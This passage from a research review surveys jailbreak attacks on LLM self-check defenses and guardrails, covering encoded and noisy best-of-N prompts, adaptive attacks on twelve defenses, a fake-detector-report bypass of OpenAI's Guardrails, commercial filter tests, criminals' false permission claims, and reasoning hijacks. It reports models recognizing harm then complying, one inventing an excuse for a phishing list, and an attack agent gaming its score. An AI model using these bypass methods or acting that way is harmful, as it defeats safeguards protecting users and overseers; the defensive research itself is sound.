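| Prompts | No defense | SAGE | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, fixed | 52 | 7 | 5 |
| Character noise, varied | 89 | 3 | 16 |
| Paraphrased, varied | 69 | not tested | 52 |
| Encoded, fixed | 95 | 67 | 13 |
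| Encoded, varied | 99 | 74 | 57 |

SAGE failed mainly because of the encoding. With fixed prompts, encoding the request raised the number broken from 7 to 67, including the 24 with usefully harmful answers. Varying the encoded prompts raised the number only to 74, which could be due to chance (the 95% interval for the increase is −2 to 16). Repetition alone did not defeat SAGE, since 100 attempts with the fixed, plain request broke only 7.

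Llama Guard 3 failed mainly because of the variation. Varying the encoded prompt raised the number broken from 13 to 57. Encoding a prompt that was already varied raised it only from 52 to 57, and that difference could again be due to chance.

A classifier reading the same text should return the same verdict almost every time. When the encoded prompt stayed fixed, Llama Guard 3 let through all 100 attempts for 10 requests, none for 86, and some for the other four. Varying the prompt gives the attacker more chances to find a version that the classifier misses. Llama Guard 3 let through only 2.6% of the noisy prompts, compared with 13.2% of the encoded ones, but it let through at least one noisy prompt for 53 requests and at least one encoded prompt for only 14.

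The generator can still refuse a request that gets past the classifier. Of the 53 requests that got through as character noise, 16 produced a harmful answer, compared with 13 of the 14 encoded requests.

The number of different prompts also matters less than whether they differ in a way that affects the classifier. Paraphrases got 86 requests past Llama Guard 3, compared with 53 for character noise. Against WildGuard, another trained classifier, noise worked better, getting 93 requests through compared with 67 for paraphrases. A developer who tests a classifier with only one kind of variation could therefore seriously misjudge it.

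A defender could try to remove the variation before the check. Zhang and colleagues did this with a step in front of WildGuard that standardized characters, capitalization and spacing, but all 100 noisy versions of each request remained distinct because the step did not unscramble the words. They also predicted that extra attempts would not weaken the classifier's protection if the attacker used only one fixed prompt, but that prediction failed too. Relative to the undefended model, the share of requests broken rose from 53% with one attempt to 61% with 100. The generator still gives a new answer each time, even when the classifier's verdict is unchanged.

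Zhang and colleagues suggest using SAGE and Llama Guard 3 together, because Llama Guard 3 could stop most fixed encoded prompts and SAGE could stop most character noise. However, they have not tested the combination against the attack that both encodes and varies prompts, which succeeded on 74 requests against SAGE alone and 57 against Llama Guard 3 alone.

### Taking away the random sampling

If the fused check fails because each attempt samples a new verdict, making the generator less random should help SAGE more than it helps other defenses. Zhang and colleagues tested this by lowering the generator's temperature from 1 to 0 while sending the same encoded prompt 100 times.

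An undefended model also becomes harder to break at temperature zero because its answers vary less, so the researchers subtracted this effect. On Llama-3.1-8B, coverage fell from 59% to 16% with SAGE, a relative drop of 73%, and from 96% to 83% without a defense, a relative drop of 14%. The difference between the two relative drops, 59 percentage points, is SAGE's net sensitivity to temperature.

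The table shows coverage at temperature 1, then at temperature 0, with the net sensitivity in parentheses. These figures include every answer the judge marked as successful, even hollow ones.

| Defense | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% → 83% | 97% → 74% | 98% → 86% | 95% → 81% |
| SAGE | 59% → 16% (59) | 12% → 0% (76) | 17% → 1% (82) | 25% → 14% (29) |
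| LLM Self Defense | 88% → 43% (38) | 58% → 31% (23) | 97% → 77% (8) | not tested |
| SelfDefend | 21% → 13% (25) | 21% → 17% (−5) | 20% → 16% (8) | 18% → 15% (2) |

SAGE was the most sensitive to temperature on every model. SelfDefend was much less sensitive, as expected, because its separate checker runs at temperature zero throughout.

Changing the generator's temperature cannot affect a checker whose temperature is fixed, so a skeptic could call this result true by definition. Zhang and colleagues reply that the definition does not predict the size of the effect. SAGE's extra drop was 1.9 to 6.8 times the drop on the undefended model, so random verdicts helped the attacker more than random answers did. The wording of SAGE's instructions was the same at both temperatures, so it cannot explain the difference.

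Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) tested four jailbreaks on small sets of prompts, without a self-check. Changing the target model's temperature when replaying the attacks shifted success rates by at most 18 points, in no consistent direction. The drops of 12 to 23 points on Zhang and colleagues' undefended models are roughly similar in size, although coverage over 100 attempts is a different measure. SAGE's 43-point drop on Llama-3.1-8B is much larger.

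LLM Self Defense is not fused, but its verdicts can still vary with the drafts. Its net sensitivity fell between those of the other two defenses on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma. On Qwen it matched SelfDefend, but the attack broke 97% of requests there, which left little room to measure any extra effect of sampling. This pattern suggests that fusion makes the problem worse, but it doesn't establish fusion as the cause, because LLM Self Defense also has different instructions and reads a different text.

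The clearest test would run SAGE's instructions in a separate call and compare a sampled verdict with a fixed one. Zhang and colleagues do not report this experiment, so readers cannot separate the benefit of moving the check into its own call from the benefit of making its verdict repeatable.

Modestly lowering the generator's temperature did little. In the main round, SAGE's coverage on Llama-3.1-8B fell only from 67% at temperature 1 to 55% at 0.5. Temperature zero worked better in this experiment, partly because the attacker kept sending the same prompt, so the 100 attempts were nearly duplicates. A real attacker could vary the encoded prompt. Hughes and colleagues showed that best-of-N stays effective at temperature zero when the prompt changes, but nobody has yet tested whether this holds for encoded prompts under SAGE.

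### When a model acts on its own analysis

SAGE's coverage varied from 12% to 59% in the temperature experiment, although the undefended models were almost equally easy to break. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues searched the first 400 characters of each response for common refusal phrases, a method that does not depend on the judge.

With SAGE, Qwen and Gemma each refused 97% of the encoded attempts, Llama-3.3-70B refused 70%, and Llama-3.1-8B refused only 33%. Without SAGE, all four models refused almost none. SAGE's instructions therefore had a large effect on every model, but some models were much more likely than others to refuse after their analysis.

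Llama-3.1-8B often treated the safety check as another task to complete, writing a long analysis that sometimes noted the topic was sensitive but neither refused nor clearly stopped. Its median response was 1,436 characters, compared with about 400 to 460 for the other three models. In the main round, 64% of its responses were neither refusals nor successful attacks. Many of these responses identified a problem but didn't go on to the refusal that was supposed to protect the user.

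Coverage fell as the refusal rate rose, from 59% on Llama-3.1-8B to 25% on the 70B model, 17% on Qwen and 12% on Gemma. Before measuring the 70B model's coverage, Zhang and colleagues correctly predicted from its refusal rate that its coverage would be between those of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen. This is encouraging evidence for their account, but it comes from only four models and one prediction.

Qwen usually refused, but it was more dangerous than Llama-3.1-8B when it didn't. Among responses in the main round that did not open with a refusal, 33% of Qwen's were successful attacks, compared with 7% of Llama's. In 31% of the successful attacks on Qwen, the model opened by declining to help and then completed the harmful task inside the code template. A developer who counts every response that opens with a refusal as safe would miss these cases.

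The researchers tried two versions of an obvious fix, which is to require the model to state a verdict. One version kept SAGE's analysis and added a mandatory final verdict, while the other removed the analysis and asked only for the verdict. They recorded in advance their prediction that both would strengthen the defense.

| Model | Published SAGE | Analysis plus verdict | Verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|
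| Llama-3.1-8B | 69% | 83% | 84% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 26% | 28% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22% | 86% | 67% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 8% | 37% | 64% |

Both changes increased the attacker's coverage on all four models. The largest increase was on Qwen, which had seemed very ready to refuse, where adding a verdict to the analysis raised coverage from 22% to 86%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that SAGE works best when the model can deliberate in its own way. Two alternative prompts are weak evidence for such a general claim, but they show that a sensible-looking edit can remove most of the protection.

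Ding and colleagues had found that rewording SAGE made little difference, but they only rephrased the instructions, while these versions changed what the model had to do. They also tested at temperature zero, so they could have missed a difference that shows up mainly over many random attempts. A developer who edits a self-check therefore needs to test the new version on the actual generator, with repeated attempts.

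### Whether to separate the check

Zhang and colleagues advise developers to keep screening separate from answering. The strongest practical argument for this is that a separate checker performs predictably when the generator changes. In a separate round, SelfDefend's checker blocked 82.0% of encoded attempts on Llama-3.1-8B, 81.6% on Qwen and 81.4% on Gemma. LLM Self Defense, which relies on the generator's own judgment, blocked 56%, 19% and 74%, respectively. A company that changes its generator can keep the same separate checker and expect similar decisions on the same requests. If the generator checks itself, the company would have to test the protection again.

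Lower sensitivity to temperature does not always mean better protection. At temperature 1, SelfDefend did much better than SAGE on Llama-3.1-8B, where the attacker broke 21% of requests against SelfDefend and 59% against SAGE. SelfDefend also did somewhat better on the 70B model. But the attacker broke fewer requests against SAGE on Gemma (12% versus 21%) and slightly fewer on Qwen (17% versus 20%). LLM Self Defense, which checks in a separate call, did worse than SAGE's fused check on all three models where the researchers tested both.

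The evidence for the advice is also inconclusive on the 70B model. SAGE was 27 points more sensitive to temperature than SelfDefend, but the 95% interval for that difference runs from −7 to 60. On the three smaller models, the intervals exclude zero.

A more serious limitation is that the temperature experiment used one fixed prompt per request. This is the most favorable case for SelfDefend, because repeating a prompt doesn't help the attacker if the checker's verdict stays the same. Llama Guard 3 also did well there, but failed when the encoded prompts varied. SelfDefend's checker is a prompted model rather than a trained classifier, so it may behave differently. But it has the same potential weakness, because each new wording gives the attacker another chance to find a request that it misses.

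Zhang and colleagues did not measure false refusals either. SelfDefend might block many encoded attacks partly because it treats unusual code exercises as suspicious, in which case it could also refuse programmers' legitimate requests. Combining SAGE with a classifier raises the same problem, since a request refused by either one would go unanswered. The researchers identify this as the next experiment to run.

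The largest generator had 70 billion parameters, and none of the generators was a frontier model. Stronger models may be better at recognizing disguised requests and acting on that recognition, or they may decode harder disguises that a small checker cannot read. The refusal results suggest large differences between models but don't show whether the defense would work better or worse with stronger ones.

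Armstrong, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Defense Against the Dark Prompts*, offer another way to make a separate verdict more stable. Their checker judges each request several times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave five verdicts per request, and the smaller Llama-3-8B gave 25. Each "harmful" verdict adds two points, each "safe" verdict subtracts one, and the system blocks the request if the total is positive. Two "harmful" verdicts out of five are therefore enough to block a request.

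This rule can make random errors much rarer. Suppose that a checker misses a harmful request 30% of the time, independently on each reading. The request would pass the five-verdict system only if at least four readings missed it, which has a probability of about 3%:

0.3⁵ + 5 × 0.7 × 0.3⁴ ≈ 0.031.

If the checker misreads the request the same way every time, repeating the check won't help. Zhou and colleagues saw this problem when a majority vote barely reduced GPT-4o-mini's errors.

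Armstrong and colleagues tested their system on 1,045 prompts that had succeeded in the original best-of-N study, and it blocked all of them with either checker. They also repeated the attack on Llama-3-8B and tested the system on 1,000 prompts that worked. The Llama checker blocked 99.8% of these and the Claude checker 99.9%. Two of the three prompts that got through asked for slanted articles on political or historical topics. Among 250 ordinary requests, the Llama checker wrongly blocked one and the Claude checker none.

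Those low false-refusal rates are encouraging, but they come from 250 ordinary questions, so they are weak evidence about requests that are sensitive but harmless. The test was also static, since the researchers did not search for prompts that could beat the checker too. All the altered prompts used character noise, which SAGE also resisted well, so the test doesn't show how well pooled verdicts would work against encoded requests.

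Armstrong and colleagues expect their system to make best-of-N attacks about 500 times harder, but not impossible. In their replication, roughly one altered prompt in 30 succeeded against the unprotected Llama-3-8B. If the checker continued to miss two in every thousand of these successful prompts, an attacker would need about 15,000 attempts per success on average. An automated program could make that many attempts against an open model at little expense, but a company hosting the model would have a good chance of noticing them.

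## Red-team studies of many defenses and of products in use

Most of the studies so far attacked one self-check or a few. Red teams, which attack systems to find weaknesses, have also tested many defenses at once and products that companies sell. Few of these studies test a self-check on its own, but their attackers are often stronger, and one study examines what real criminals typed.

### Twelve defenses under attack

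In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published attacks on 12 defenses. They tested two against jailbreaks and ten against prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in a web page, email or other text that a model reads on a user's behalf.

The researchers used four kinds of attack. One follows gradients through the model. Another uses reinforcement learning to train a language model that proposes attack text. A third searches for prompts by keeping a pool of promising ones and having a language model write variations on them. The fourth kind came from an online competition with more than 500 participants. For each defense, the researchers chose the attack that seemed most likely to beat it. They checked the successes by hand because automated judges can be fooled.

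| Defense | How it works | Tested against | Success of automated adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPO | Adds a safety prompt found by gradient search | Jailbreaks | 96–98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | Jailbreaks | 100% |
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text | Prompt injection | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Prompt injection | Above 95% |
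| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | Prompt injection | 100% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | Prompt injection | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | Prompt injection | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | Prompt injection | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Tests whether a text distracts a second model from a secret task | Prompt injection | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
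| MELON | Compares two runs of the model | Prompt injection | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge |

Most of the original papers reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues got similar results with fixed attacks, which succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. The figures in the table are not comparable across defenses, because the researchers generally tested each defense on the benchmark its designers had used.

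Most of the search attack's success against MELON came from search and feedback rather than knowledge of the design. MELON runs the model once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a neutral request for a summary. If both runs take the same action, such as sending an email, the instruction probably came from the untrusted text. Without knowing this, the attack succeeded 76% of the time because it happened to find text that triggered the action only in the normal run. When the attacker knew the full design, the search soon produced text that instructed the model to behave differently if it was summarizing, and the success rate rose to 95%.

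Human competitors did even better than the automated attacks. On a subset of the scenarios, the search attack succeeded in 69% and the competitors succeeded in all of them. The competitors' result counts a scenario as broken if any participant broke it, so it shows what a large group can do, not what a typical attacker would achieve.

### What carries over to self-checks

None of the 12 is strictly a self-check defense. RPO resembles Self-Reminder: it adds safety instructions to the generator's prompt but never asks for a verdict. Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the attacks that work on models with such prompts and those that work on models without them. SAGE did change which attacks work, stopping most of Zhang and colleagues' encoded attempts. The 96–98% for RPO is therefore a poor estimate of how a fused check would do.

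The detectors are the defenses most similar to a separate check, but the three with published designs are small trained classifiers, not prompted language models. The attacker also saw each detector's confidence score, whereas a self-check normally shows the user only a refusal.

The detectors also had a harder task in one respect, because an injected instruction can look ordinary. One successful attack presented deleting a file as a step required by company policy, and a detector can't flag every such text without blocking legitimate ones. A checker that reads a draft answer has more evidence, because the draft usually has to contain the harmful material to be useful to the attacker. Attackers can weaken this advantage by encoding the answer or splitting the request, but the same effort would probably beat a good checker of harmful answers less often than the 71% or 90% achieved against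 injection detectors.

The unreliability of the original tests does carry over to self-checks. The 12 defenses work in quite different ways, and for each of them, a low success rate for fixed or generic attacks failed to predict how it would fare against an attacker who adapted. There is no obvious reason for self-checks to be an exception, and PRP and STACK showed directly that some are not. But Nasr and colleagues set out to learn whether defenses could be broken, not how hard it was, so their study gives little evidence of how much work a given self-check adds for the attacker.

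Even detectors that attackers can bypass are easy to deploy and block some unsophisticated attacks, so the researchers recommend them as one limited part of a larger defense.

### Attack algorithms written by AI agents

Adapting an attack to each defense takes skilled labor, which is one reason researchers often skip it. *Claudini* (2026) describes a way to give much of that work to AI agents. The researchers gave an agent, Claude Opus 4.6 running in a coding tool, more than 30 published attack algorithms and their results. In each of about 100 rounds, the agent proposed a new algorithm, wrote the code, tested it with a fixed amount of computation and studied the result. The agent wrote programs that search for an adversarial suffix, as GCG does, rather than writing jailbreaks itself.

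One target was gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that decides whether a message breaks a written policy. OpenAI trained it for this task, but the developer using it writes the policy, so it works much like a separate model prompted to check messages.

The agent developed its algorithms on a single harmful request. The researchers then tested them on 40 other requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best of the older algorithms fooled the checker on 19 of the 40 (47.5%). The best algorithms from two independent agent runs fooled it on 30 (75%) and 32 (80%).

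In Zhou and colleagues' study, readable sentences added to harmful answers changed at most 1.2% of this model's verdicts. The model evidently resists simple framing but is still highly vulnerable to a gradient search. The suffixes also made it skip its reasoning and go straight to a verdict of "safe". Wang and colleagues suggested that checkers are harder to fool if they must identify the harm before deciding, but that helps only if the attacker can't make the checker skip that step.

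These results should be discounted somewhat because the search requires the checker's weights, which anyone can download in this case but not for most commercial checkers. The researchers also attacked the checker alone, so their suffixes did not have to make a generator produce a harmful answer as well.

Most of the agents' progress came from combining published algorithms and tuning the settings. They did much worse without the library of earlier attacks. In one run, the agent ran out of real improvements and began to game the score, for example by using a longer suffix than the rules allowed. This improved its results on the training request but not on the held-out ones.

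Some of the algorithms nevertheless worked well on models that weren't used to develop them. Agents developed one set on the task of making three small models output random strings. When the researchers ran those algorithms on the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta SecAlign, the best one succeeded in all 50 prompt-injection tests, while the best older algorithm succeeded in 82% after automatic tuning. The attacker still needed Meta SecAlign's weights, because the algorithm had to search for a new suffix on that model.

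The researchers argue that every new defense should withstand attacks by such agents before anyone calls it robust. This seems reasonable for self-checks built on open models, since the code is public and the agent carries out most of the attack.

### OpenAI's Guardrails

Companies also sell or give away checks for other developers to use. On October 6, 2025, OpenAI released Guardrails, a toolkit that includes a jailbreak detector. The detector prompts a language model to score its confidence that the user's input is a jailbreak. By default, inputs that score 0.7 or higher are blocked.

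Four days later, McCauley and Schulz (2025) reported in *Same Model, Different Hat* that they had gotten past it. Both work at HiddenLayer, which sells AI security. They began with a jailbreak that disguised a request for dangerous biological information, and the detector blocked it with 95% confidence. They then added text that imitated the detector's own report and suggested a lower score. The detector returned a score just under the threshold, and the request reached the answering model, which gave harmful instructions. When the researchers lowered the threshold slightly, the system blocked the same prompt, which suggests that the added text had determined the score.

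They used a similar trick against a second detector in the toolkit, meant to catch prompt injection. A web page contained a hidden instruction to send the user's secret to an outside address. The detector caught the first version but missed the version that included a fake report.

This clearly demonstrates that a prompted checker can follow instructions in the text it is judging, on default settings and without the attacker having access to weights. But there are only two cases, and McCauley and Schulz do not say how many versions they tried. Their post doesn't mention turning on the separate moderation filter that OpenAI recommends for plainly harmful requests. HiddenLayer also benefits commercially if developers conclude that built-in checks are not enough.

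McCauley and Schulz blame the use of one kind of model for both answering and judging. The two cases can't establish that, because the researchers did not repeat the attack with a checker from another model family. The added text targeted the detector's report format and might have worked on any model that follows instructions in its input.

The choice of checker probably mattered. OpenAI's documentation for the jailbreak detector gives results for four models on 4,000 fixed conversations, half of them jailbreaks. On the ranking score, 0.5 is no better than random guessing and 1 is perfect.

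| Checker | Ranking score | Jailbreaks caught with false alarms held to 1% | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | 0.999 | 100% | 3.0 s |
| gpt-5 | 0.994 | 99.7% | 7.4 s |
| gpt-4.1-mini (default) | 0.928 | 0% | 1.5 s |
| gpt-5-mini | 0.813 | 0% | 7.1 s |

The default is the fastest of the four but far from the most accurate. Its 0% probably means that it gave its highest score to more than 1% of the harmless conversations, so no threshold could catch jailbreaks while keeping false alarms to 1%. HiddenLayer therefore beat one of the weaker available checkers. Nobody has reported whether gpt-4.1 would have resisted the same text, and OpenAI's figures can't answer that because they come from a static test.

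Malwarebytes' *Researchers break OpenAI guardrails* (2025) covered the attack but included no reply from OpenAI. It noted that OpenAI had warned developers in December 2023 that language models used as guardrails have "the same vulnerabilities as your base LLM call itself".

### Filters on commercial platforms

Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, ran a larger test in early 2025. Its study, *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market*, compared the filters of three unnamed major cloud platforms. The team set every filter to its strictest level and put the same language model behind all three. They then sent 1,000 harmless requests and 123 jailbreak prompts from a public benchmark, each of which had already worked on some model.

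| | Platform 1 | Platform 2 | Platform 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks blocked by the input filter | 53% | 91% | 92% |
| Harmless requests blocked by the input filter | 0.1% | 0.6% | 13.1% |
| Harmful answers caught by the output filter | 9 of 14 | 13 of 14 | 8 of 14 |

Platforms 2 and 3 blocked almost the same number of jailbreaks, 112 and 114, but Platform 3 also blocked 131 harmless requests, while Platform 2 blocked only six. Most of the harmless requests Platform 3 blocked were math questions.

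The last row comes from a separate run with the input filters turned off. The model refused 109 of the 123 jailbreaks, which left only 14 harmful answers for the output filters to catch. Five harmful answers reached the user on Platform 1, one on Platform 2 and six on Platform 3. Unit 42 could truthfully report that Platform 3 stopped 95% of the jailbreaks in this run, but that figure includes the model's refusals, and the output filter missed six of the 14 harmful answers. Fourteen cases are too few for a precise estimate, but they show that a model's own refusals can make a mediocre filter look good.

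Unit 42's counts mostly add up, except for Platform 1's input filter, where it reports 65 jailbreaks blocked and 51 missed, leaving seven unaccounted for. The filter's true block rate could be anywhere from 53% to 59%, which doesn't change the comparison. A bigger limitation is that Unit 42 does not describe how the filters work, so they may be trained classifiers, prompted models or lists of rules. The test was also static, meaning that the jailbreaks were not adapted to the filters.

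Unit 42's March 2026 follow-up, *Open, Closed and Broken*, automated the rewording. A program took questions about building four kinds of weapon and made 100 variants of each by adding stock phrases, repeating keywords and removing words. An open content filter passed 97% to 99% of the variants as harmless. One closed model gave information about the weapon's ingredients for 5% to 16% of the variants on three of the weapons and 90% on the fourth. A test on one request could therefore have missed the weakness. Unit 42 does not report how the filter classified the original questions, so it is unclear how many of the filter's errors the rewording caused.

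Unit 42's *Auditing the Gatekeepers* also reports a 99% success rate in using ordinary formatting symbols to get past "AI judges" that enforce safety policies. The research behind it, *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025), tested whether such symbols made models mark wrong answers to math and reasoning problems as correct. Li, Wu and Liu state that they did not try to bypass safety filters, so the 99% does not apply to self-checks. The weakness might well extend to safety verdicts, since both kinds of judge choose between two words.

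### What real attackers typed

The attackers in these studies were all researchers. In August 2026, Cisco Talos, the threat intelligence group of the networking company Cisco, published an analysis of how criminals and other intruders had used AI coding assistants, including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. These users had accidentally left their prompt logs exposed online. Talos collected the logs and studied how the users had gotten around the models' restrictions.

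It found that most users claimed to have permission, and it found no sophisticated encoding. Users said they owned the server, that the task was part of a hacking competition, or that a company was paying them to look for flaws. Some wrote the claim into the assistant's stored memory so that it applied to every later session. Others spread a project over several sessions and files so that no request revealed the whole plan.

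One user asked for help testing a home network against denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic, and the model built a tool for this. The model began to object when the user's questions showed that nearly 2,000 Android televisions were connecting, but by then the user had a working version. Another model described a mass-mailing project as close to phishing, then dropped the objection when the user said the recipients were former customers. The names of the mailing lists contradicted this, and the model made up an innocent explanation for them.

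A self-check might have helped in the mailing case, because the evidence was in the conversation and the checker would not have been trying to complete the task. It would have helped less with an unsupported claim of ownership. Whether "test my server" is harmless or criminal depends on who owns the server, and a checker reading the same text has no more information about that than the generator. A developer could require proof of ownership or refuse all such requests, but refusing them all would shut out the many people who test security for a living. Nick Biasini of Talos made the same point in Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), though he had hoped for more protection than the logs showed.

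The closest controlled evidence is the test by Thota and colleagues, whose rewritten requests also claimed an innocent purpose. Those requests were harmful no matter who made them, while in Talos's cases whether a request was harmful often depended on who was asking, which is harder for any checker to judge.

Splitting a task among agents also worked outside the laboratory. One group built a toolkit called Hephaestus with more than a dozen specialized agents, whose instructions used neutral verbs and never included the whole mission. Talos found that the group had broken into several organizations, mainly in Southeast Asia, with little or no sign that the models had resisted. Glukhov and colleagues had described this attack in theory.

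Models sometimes refused and kept refusing. One declined to run an exploit against a live website without written authorization, and another wouldn't help probe an app on the messaging service Telegram. The person probing the app switched to a model without safety restrictions, which completed the work.

### How often defenders meet a strong attacker

Talos's logs suggest that many attackers are much weaker than researchers assume and still succeed. The logs don't show how common strong attackers are, because people who leave their records exposed are probably less careful than average. Talos also does not report how many attempts failed. The logs come mainly from computer crime, where a plausible excuse is easy to find. Someone seeking help with a biological weapon has fewer excuses and may need a more technical attack.

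Skilled attacks on commercial products can be cheap. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organization FAR.AI, estimates the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held under the same conditions. Persistence in conversation may also be enough to break a model. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cisco researchers got past the safeguards of major chatbots within five turns, with success rates of up to 88%. Neither result measures the effect of self-critique separately, but both suggest that strong attackers are rare for reasons other than money.

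A better explanation may be that most attackers have easier options. Someone who can get an answer by claiming to own a server has no reason to spend days on a gradient search, and someone who meets a firm refusal can switch to an unrestricted model. If companies improved their checks against simple lies, some attackers would give up or go elsewhere, and others might turn to stronger methods. The current mix of attacks is therefore a poor guide to the attacks people would use against a better check.

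*OpenAI's new safety tools are designed to make AI models harder to jailbreak* (Nolan, 2025) reports critics' concern that publishing the weights of gpt-oss-safeguard would help attackers find its weak spots. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative replied that determined jailbreakers would succeed anyway, so it made sense to give developers tools against everyone else.

How well that argument holds depends on what the product could be used for. A shop's customer service bot mostly needs to stop casual misuse, so a self-check that blocks copied jailbreaks and obvious lies may be good enough even if an expert could beat it in an afternoon. If a product could help someone with a weapon that could kill thousands, a single successful attack matters more than the average result, so the rare expert is the right attacker to test against. Experts can also pass on their methods.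 Bayoumi and colleagues' successful prompts rarely worked on a second model, which limits the value of sharing them. But an agent that can write a new search program for each target lets experts share their skill more easily than their prompts.

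## Comparisons across stronger models and longer reasoning

Most researchers who directly attacked self-checks used open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters or older commercial models such as GPT-3.5, so their results may not hold for stronger models. A stronger checker may help, as GPT-4 did in Brown and colleagues' tests, but a stronger generator can also follow more elaborately disguised requests.

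Developers also train many newer models to write out intermediate reasoning steps, which users often can't see, before answering. A reasoning model may consider whether a request is harmful even if no defense prompts it to, and some researchers train this habit directly. For example, *Enhancing Model Defense Against Jailbreaks with Proactive Safety Reasoning* (2025) describes fine-tuning a model to analyze the intent behind each request before responding. Nearly all the evidence on reasoning and jailbreaks concerns behavior learned in training, so it is only indirect evidence about prompted self-checks.

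### More time to reason

In January 2025, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether models resist attacks better when they reason for longer. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, they varied how much two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, reasoned. They did not train the models against these attacks, and they added no defensive prompt in the text experiments.

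The clearest gains came on tasks with an unambiguous right answer. In one task, the model had to solve a math problem and ignore a marked passage the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make the model output 42, or the right answer plus one. With enough reasoning, the attacker's success rate fell, in many cases to nearly zero. Longer reasoning also helped when the researchers replayed 35 known jailbreaks on 60 harmful requests, even though they scored each request by the worst tenth of the responses.

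Longer reasoning did not help against an adaptive attacker seeking harmful information. An attacking model had up to 25 attempts to rewrite each request, using descriptions of how the target had responded so far. It succeeded within a few attempts no matter how long the target reasoned.

Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to the scoring rather than a failure of robustness. The attacker often removed the harmful purpose and asked for general information on the same subject. The judge compared the answer with the original request, so it could count an acceptable answer as a successful attack. This probably explains some of the successes, but the researchers do not report how many. Self-checks face the same difficulty, since longer reasoning can help a checker apply a clear rule but can't settle what a vague rule means.

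Forty people also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They searched until they had 20 successful prompts per level, and the researchers then replayed each prompt at the other four levels.

| | Level 1 (least reasoning) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (most reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
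| Success of prompts found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The highest level of reasoning made jailbreaks twice as much work to find but did not prevent them. Replayed prompts also became less effective as reasoning increased, though their success rate hardly changed after level 3.

Longer reasoning did not always help. At all but the lowest level, attacks succeeded more often when the model reasoned for an unusually long time than when it reasoned for a typical time. The model seems to have spent some of the longest reasoning in unproductive loops, but confusing attacks may also have caused both the long reasoning and the failures. Another attack made the model reason less, and it worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview.

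Later studies suggest that the benefit of longer reasoning depends on the setting. Wu and Xiang (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that longer reasoning also made smaller open models more robust, but made them less robust if the attacker could access the reasoning. This may matter for fused checks, whose analysis can appear in the reply. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning helps only if the model is already fairly robust. In its tests, a model that reads images gained little from reasoning until the researchers hardened its image-processing component.

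### Recognizing harm and answering anyway

A reasoning model can identify a request as harmful and then comply with it. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, using 2,000 prompts from the public WildJailbreak collection. In nearly 80% of the unsafe cases they analyzed, the model had recognized the risk before it answered. For DeepSeek-R1, the share was 93.7%.

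The five models added a warning and answered anyway in 57% to 59% of these cases. In another 37% to 41%, they assumed an innocent purpose, such as education.

*Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) found similar behavior without any jailbreak. The study compared ordinary chat models with versions trained to reason about subjects such as mathematics and code. On 313 plainly harmful requests, the original models had ASRs below 5%, while the reasoning versions had ASRs of 60% to 95%. Yet when asked only to classify the requests, the reasoning versions labeled 95% to 99% of them unsafe.

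The attack success rates may be somewhat inflated, because Yong and Bach set the threshold for harm at 2 on a scale from 1 to 5. They found reasoning that argued the harm away in only 20% to 60% of the successful attacks. In the rest, the extra training may have made the model more compliant. Measurements inside one model support both explanations. Training made it more inclined to comply, and its internal representation of the request's harmfulness weakened after its reasoning assumed an innocent purpose.

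These findings favor a separate check over a fused one. In a fused check, the model can recognize harm and then reverse its judgment as it continues to reason. A separate checker returns a verdict that ordinary software can enforce. But the 95–99% accuracy was on undisguised requests, so it doesn't show how well these models would classify text designed to deceive them.

Both groups reduced the problem through training. After Yong and Bach added as few as 50 examples of safety reasoning to one model's training data, the model refused more than 95% of harmful requests. In one of their two methods, Mao and colleagues trained models on reasoning that ended with a self-check. This reduced Qwen3-32B's average ASR on five safety tests from 40% to 10%, but also lowered its average score on reasoning tests by about two points. The result shows that a model can learn to check its own reasoning, but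 it doesn't show that a prompt would have the same effect.

### Attacks that steer the reasoning

In those studies, the models' own reasoning led them to comply, but attackers can also cause this deliberately. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (Zhao, Fu et al., 2025) introduces an attack that makes a model do a lot of harmless reasoning before it deals with the harmful request. On 100 HarmBench requests, the attack succeeded 94% to 100% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini, Grok 3 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.

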